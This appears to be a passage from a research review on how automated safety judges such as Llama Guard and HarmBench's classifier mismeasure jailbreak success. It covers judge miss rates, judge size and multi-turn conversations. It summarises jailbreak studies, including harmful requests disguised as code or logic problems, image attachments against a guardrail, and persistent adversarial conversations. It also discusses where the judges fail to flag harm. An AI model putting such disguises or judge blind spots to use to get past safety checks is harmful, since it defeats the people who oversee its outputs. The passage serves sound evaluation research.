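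These studies also define a harmful reply differently, so a judge can look inaccurate because it applies a different definition from the annotators. Schwinn and colleagues count a reply as harmful if it tries to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. MLCommons counts a reply as a violation if it gives usable help or endorses the harmful act. Its nine reviewers agreed well on the final verdict for 40 replies (reliability 0.88), but much less on whether a reply endorsed harm (0.54) or enabled it (0.63). One reviewer alone labelled the rest of the 859 replies.

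### Looking for unequal errors

To tell whether a judge is a confound, researchers need human labels for each model, attack or condition they compare, not just a single accuracy figure.

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compares its judge's verdicts with human labels. An annotator labelled 250 replies from four versions of an attack, with extra replies from near the judge's threshold. Using the human labels would raise the baseline version's success rate by 7.2 points and lower another's by 3.4, changing the difference between them by 10.6 points. The judge's errors clearly varied by version, but the differences in success rate were large enough that none of the main orderings reversed.

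High overall agreement can hide an error in one condition. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five of its errors were false alarms. It measured a jailbreak rate of 32.3% in one control condition, but the raters found far less harm there. The false alarms made the control look too similar to the condition it was meant to contrast with.

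*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, provides the most informative check of a judge on frontier models' replies. The models were tested for jailbreaks that elicit help with weapons or cyberattacks. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies, and the report gives the automated judge's errors separately for each target model, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

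| Target model | Replies labelled | Harmful, by human labels | Harmful, by the judge | Harmful replies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 of 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 5 | 2 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 172 | 92 | 68 | 29 of 92 | 5 of 80 |
| Grok 4.3 | 228 | 163 | 126 | 40 of 163 | 3 of 65 |

The judge missed a quarter to a third of the harmful replies from Gemini and Grok, but it ranked the four models in the same order as the human labels did. Timm and colleagues conclude that its errors don't affect comparisons between models. That conclusion is reasonable for the large gap between the two weaker models and the two stronger ones. Comparisons between subjects are less certain, because the judge missed 33% of harmful replies about biology but only 11% of those about cyberattacks. A model's biological risk will therefore look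 too small relative to its cyber risk.

The table gives the results before a second review, in which reviewers relabelled the 84 replies where the judge and the annotator disagreed. They did this without seeing either verdict, and 18 of the human labels changed. This lowered the judge's overall miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6% and its FPR from 2.9% to 2.3%. But the review could only improve the judge's measured results, because the reviewers didn't recheck the replies where the judge and the annotator agreed, and both could have made the same mistake on those.

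Even the lower miss rate, 23.6%, can change the leaderboard's main count, the number of "universal" jailbreaks. A jailbreak counts as universal if its measured success rate exceeds 75% in at least one subject. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 76%, and one that worked 90% of the time would score about 69% and wouldn't count. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some successful jailbreaks. For GPT-5.5, the judge missed all five harmful replies in the sample. Five are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the evidence for GPT-5.5's record of no universal jailbreaks depends more on how rarely people found harm in its replies than on the judge's ability to detect it.

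## The same responses scored by small and large judges

A small judge costs less to run than a large one, but it may make more mistakes, and it may misjudge some chatbots more often than others. Researchers can measure the effect of changing judges by having two judges score the same stored replies from a target model. Any difference in the harmful-response rate then comes from the judges. Without human labels, though, the comparison doesn't show which judge is right, and judges of different sizes usually differ in other ways too.

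### From gpt-5-nano to gpt-5-mini

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) first used gpt-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, as the judge. Partway through their work, they switched to gpt-5-mini, the next size up, and used it to rescore all the stored replies.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues studied guardrails for chatbots that accept images. One guardrail, ECSO, has the chatbot check its own reply and write a new one if the reply fails, but the check runs only when the user has attached an image. The researchers disguised harmful requests as programming or logic problems and sent each one with and without an irrelevant picture. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, first without the picture and then with it, and the fall in percentage points. Each rate comes from 100 replies.

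| Target model | Disguise | gpt-5-nano | Fall | gpt-5-mini | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | code | 79 → 32 | 47 | 68 → 21 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | logic | 67 → 27 | 40 | 65 → 25 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | code | 68 → 21 | 47 | 55 → 12 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | logic | 55 → 26 | 29 | 42 → 17 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | code | 83 → 10 | 73 | 68 → 5 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | logic | 59 → 13 | 46 | 39 → 10 | 29 |
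| GPT-4o mini | code | 68 → 4 | 64 | 54 → 1 | 53 |
| GPT-4o mini | logic | 62 → 4 | 58 | 54 → 4 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | code | 1 → 0 | 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | logic | 56 → 41 | 15 | 52 → 28 | 24 |

The picture reduced attack success under both judges in nine of the ten rows. The exception was Claude with code, where hardly any attacks succeeded even without the picture. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the larger judge lowered the success rates with and without the picture by the same amount, so the reduction stayed the same. Elsewhere the reduction changed under the larger judge, shrinking from 46 points to 29 for Flash-Lite with logic and growing from 15 to 24 for Claude with logic.

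Across 60 combinations of model, attack and defence, the rate was on average 6.8 points lower with gpt-5-mini as the judge than with gpt-5-nano, and 12.3 points lower where there was no defence. Random variation is too small to explain the difference. When a judge scored the same 100 Flash-Lite replies twice, 3 to 7 verdicts changed, but the rate moved by 1 point.

The change of judge had more effect on comparisons between chatbots. On logic requests without the picture, gpt-5-nano gave Flash-Lite 59% and Claude 56%, so Claude looked slightly safer. gpt-5-mini gave Flash-Lite 39% and Claude 52%, so Flash-Lite looked safer by 13 points. This is the most striking of several possible comparisons, and with 100 replies per rate, some of the difference could be due to chance. Still, changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two chatbots without overturning the result of a test of one defence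 on one chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues also had three frontier models from three providers rescore 40 of these sets of replies. Attaching the picture reduced attack success under all three, as it had under gpt-5-nano. But on requests disguised as code, the four judges' attack success rates differed by a factor of two to four. Their verdicts differed on replies that contained a working program structure without the harmful content, and how to score those replies depends as much on the definition of a successful attack as on the judge's ability.

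Agreement among judges can be misleading, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. A shared error could explain the fall here only if it depended on whether the picture was attached. It might to some extent, because many replies without the picture were partly completed code, which is hard to judge. When the picture was attached, ECSO often replaced such replies with plain refusals, which are easy to judge. This would explain why every judge found a fall but its size varied between judges.

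A bigger problem with these measurements than the judge was that ECSO's check received the original, undisguised request, which a real defender wouldn't have. When Zhang and colleagues gave the check only what the attacker had sent, the largest fall, 63 points with gpt-5-mini as the judge, shrank to 3.

### Gaps that depend on the target model and the attack

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5,269,564 replies from 25 models under ten attack methods. The judges were StrongREJECT's, a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and HarmBench's, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

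The attack success rate was consistently lower with StrongREJECT's judge, as Beyer and colleagues expected from its narrower definition of success. The gap between the judges reached 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models, and it varied even among four chatbots derived from the same model, Mistral 7B. Because the gap varies, switching judges could change how chatbots or attacks rank.

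Part of the variation between attacks may come from the number of attempts. Beyer and colleagues judged every prompt that an attack tried, and in such a test one flagged reply is enough for the attack to count as a success. More attempts can therefore widen the gap between two judges even if their error rates stay the same. Suppose one judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies and another 0.5%, with independent errors. After 25 harmless replies, the first would have reported a success 2.5% of the time and the second 11.8%, a gap of about 9 points. After 200, the figures would be 18.1% and 63.3%, a gap of about 45 points.

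Error rates can also change, because attacks and defences may produce replies unlike anything in a judge's training data. Beyer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that judges raised more false alarms on chatbots with a defence called circuit breakers than on ordinary ones.

Their large comparison had no human labels. They argue that if two judges disagree, at least one must disagree with people. But the judges use different definitions of success, so each could be right by its own definition.

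Another of their examples does include human labels. In published results on StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests, an automated judge rated about 87.5% of replies from OpenAI's o1 as safe, compared with 78.9% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (Beyer and colleagues estimated these figures from a chart.) If the models were equally safe, a difference that large would occur by chance only about four times in 1,000. Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge understated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by 4.5, which accounts for most of the apparent difference between the models.

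### Is size the cause?

Several of these results support criticism of small judges. Replacing a judge with a smaller one can change the harmful-response rate by different amounts for different chatbots, which makes the judge a confound. A small model may also be less able to follow unusual replies, such as half-finished code, so its errors could be concentrated on the chatbots and attacks that produce such replies. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) had two judges score the same completions. A guard with 2 billion parameters flagged 4.4% of them, and the 13-billion-parameter HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. In a hand-labelled sample from a related run, the guard's flags were correct far less often than the classifier's, but the guard caught more of the harmful completions.

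However, the smaller judge doesn't consistently flag more or fewer responses. Biroli's 2-billion-parameter guard flagged more responses than the HarmBench classifier, while StrongREJECT's judge, also with 2 billion parameters, flagged fewer. Size can't explain both results. The two small judges differ in their training and in what they count as harm, and those differences must matter more than the number of parameters. All three models are small by the usual standards, so neither comparison tests a large judge.

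Gao's human labels also suggest that training matters more than size. The HarmBench classifier caught almost all the harmful replies, while three general models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65%. One of the three, Qwen2.5 7B, is about the size of a typical guard. A small judge can therefore do very well, at least on familiar material.

A larger judge doesn't guarantee a stable measurement either. In the experiment with twelve prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and rewording its instructions changed one chatbot's rate by 24 points. Copyright requests probably contributed much of that change. Beyer and colleagues excluded those requests, so the change isn't directly comparable with their 24-point gap between judges.

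In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters doesn't predict a judge's stability within one model family. The table shows their results for Qwen3 judges with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, in that order in each cell. The middle columns give the percentage of items on which the judge gave the same answer, and the last column gives the change, in points, that JudgeSense attributes to rewording.

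| Task | Same wording | Reworded | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 91.2 / 93.0 / 99.6 | 85.2 / 88.8 / 95.2 | −6.0 / −4.2 / −4.4 |
| Coherence | 72.8 / 78.0 / 97.6 | 56.0 / 57.6 / 70.4 | −16.8 / −20.4 / −27.2 |
| Relevance | 90.8 / 96.0 / 99.2 | 87.0 / 93.2 / 95.2 | −3.2 / −0.4 / −3.6 |
| Preference | 82.7 / 91.2 / 99.6 | 76.9 / 86.9 / 95.4 | −6.5 / −5.0 / −2.7 |

The effects for relevance and preference are based on only one order of the answers, so they don't exactly equal the difference between the other two columns.

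The larger judges repeated their answers more often on every task, with either kind of prompt. As the judges got larger, the separate effect of rewording shrank for preference, grew for coherence, and fell then rose for the other two tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues require at least 90% self-agreement, which excludes the figures for the two smaller judges on coherence and the smallest on preference.

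The smaller Qwen3 judges were noisier, but not clearly more sensitive to wording. Random changes in verdicts mostly cancel out in a harmful-response rate, so noise alone wouldn't usually make one chatbot look safer than another. JudgeSense has no safety task and doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether small judges make more mistakes about harm.

In another pair of judges from the same data, the larger one looks better. Rewording reduced agreement more for Llama 3 8B than for Llama 3.3 70B on all four tasks, including by 11.4 points versus 4.8 on factual accuracy. But the 70B model was also released later, so better training could explain the difference.

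### Varying size and nothing else

To isolate the effect of judge size, researchers would need judges of different sizes from the same model family and generation, trained on the same data. Each judge would get the same instructions and score the same stored replies from several chatbots. People would also label replies from every chatbot, so that researchers could calculate each judge's TPR and FPR separately for each chatbot.

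The variation in those rates between chatbots matters most, because a judge that is equally poor on all of them preserves the ranking. If the smallest judge's FPR were 5% on one chatbot and 25% on another, while a larger judge's stayed near 5% on both, that would be good evidence that the smaller judge distorts comparisons. Researchers should also compare the judges at thresholds that give them the same overall FPR, because if a small judge merely flags more readily, changing its threshold would fix the problem without a larger model.

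Published tests that meet all these conditions are hard to find. The comparison between gpt-5-nano and gpt-5-mini comes closest for safety verdicts, because both models scored the same replies and belong to the same family. But there were no human labels, and the two models may differ in training as well as size.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compared judges' verdicts with human labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with people more often than the larger Claude Sonnet 5 did, though the two models come from different generations. GPT-4o mini, another small model, agreed with people more often than either. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared pairs of models that were closer in date, but they tested for biases, not accuracy. A misplaced apology influenced GPT-4o slightly more than GPT-4o mini, while GPT-4o mini showed more position bias when the replies differed.

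Qwen3Guard would suit a better test because it comes in several sizes. If the larger versions' error rates varied less between chatbots, that would support the case against small judges. The evidence so far clearly shows that a judge's errors can distort a comparison, but nobody has shown that the judge's size is the reason.

### Llama Guard as the judge of long conversations

The choice of judge also matters when researchers compare early and late replies from the same chatbot. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested whether chatbots become less safe when a user keeps pursuing a harmful goal. They labelled every reply with Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters.

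Salmani and Lewis tested three open models with one harmful request about specialised medical advice and another about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user and was told to keep pursuing the original goal. They count each message after the opening request as one level of depth, so a conversation of depth 101 contains 51 chatbot replies.

For the short conversations, they generated two continuations at every step, down to the sixth reply. This produced 2,048 paths per starting point, and they repeated the process ten times. For the long conversations, they followed 2,500 separate paths for each combination of model and request. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

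| Target model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B | weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The first-reply rates are uncertain because each rate in the short experiment comes from only 20 replies, two in each of ten repetitions. The table for the long experiment lists the same six starting rates, so they may come from the same replies. A chatbot that gave 20 safe replies out of 20 could still have a true rate as low as about 83%. But that uncertainty is small compared with a fall to 22% or 44%.

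The more serious problem is that the fall could come from the chatbot, the judge or both. The chatbot may give in to repeated requests and produce more harmful replies, or the judge may start labelling harmless replies unsafe after receiving a long history of harmful requests. A long history could also make Llama Guard miss harm, as irrelevant passages did in She and colleagues' experiment. In that case, the chatbots' safety would have fallen by more than the table suggests.

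Salmani and Lewis didn't check Llama Guard's verdicts against human labels or another judge, leaving both to future work. Using one judge throughout prevents differences between judges from affecting the results, but that judge's error rates could still differ between the first reply and the fifty-first. They acknowledge that the increasingly hostile context could influence verdicts based on the full conversation. They describe comparing scores with and without that context as an initial check, but publish no results from it. They also don't say how much of the conversation Llama Guard received for the main results.

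Llama Guard's usual error rates don't apply here. Its true positive rate (TPR) in Meta's own test was 69%, and at that rate it would flag about 69% of the replies even if every one were harmful. But in the published results, it flagged 72% of GPT-OSS's replies, 78% of Llama's and 85% of Gemma's at the end of the medical conversations. Perhaps the harm in these replies was unusually easy to recognise, or the conversation history made the judge flag more readily.

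Some evidence suggests that Llama Guard doesn't simply flag more of everything as a conversation grows. It also labelled the simulated user's messages, and the share of these it called safe generally rose while the share of safe chatbot replies fell. Salmani and Lewis use this to argue that the fall wasn't simply a response to more openly harmful requests. But requests and replies are different kinds of text, and a hostile history might affect Llama Guard's verdicts only when it assesses replies.

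### How to separate the judge from the chatbot

A better test would place the same reply early and late in a conversation, after the same user message each time so that it still made sense. If Llama Guard passed a plain refusal after a short history but flagged it after a long one, the judge would be at fault, since the refusal is harmless in both places.

The same method can divide the measured change into two parts. Let F(replies, history) be the share of replies that the judge flags when they follow a given history. The increase in flagged replies over the conversation is

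F(late, long) − F(early, short)

= [F(late, long) − F(late, short)] + [F(late, short) − F(early, short)].

The first bracketed expression compares the same late replies after different histories, so it measures the judge's reaction to the history. The second compares different replies after the same short history, so it measures the change in the replies. For example, a judge might flag 10% of early replies and 80% of late replies in their original places, but only 55% of the late replies after a short history. Of the 70-point increase, 25 points come from the history and 45 from the replies. Researchers should also score the early replies at the end of the conversation, because the judge may react to history differently when a reply is a clear refusal.

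A judge isn't always wrong to change its verdict on a reply because of the earlier conversation. "Yes, double it" is harmless in a conversation about a cake recipe but may be dangerous in one about medication. To identify errors, human annotators would need to read and label each reply in both contexts. If their labels stayed the same while the judge's verdict changed, the judge would be wrong in one of the two.

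Another check is to score the replies without any history. The judge then receives the same input for a given reply wherever it came from, so differences between repeated verdicts on it reflect only random variation. If the original replies still looked less safe at later turns, the judge's reaction to the long history couldn't be the whole explanation. If the decline disappeared, human labels would be needed to determine whether the history had caused the judge to make errors or had exposed harm that wasn't visible in the replies alone.

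These runs need only the stored conversations and some human labels. Separating the effect of length from that of hostile content would also require harmless histories of the same length, which researchers would have to write or take from other conversations. Salmani and Lewis are in the best position to run the test because they withhold their full conversations to prevent misuse.
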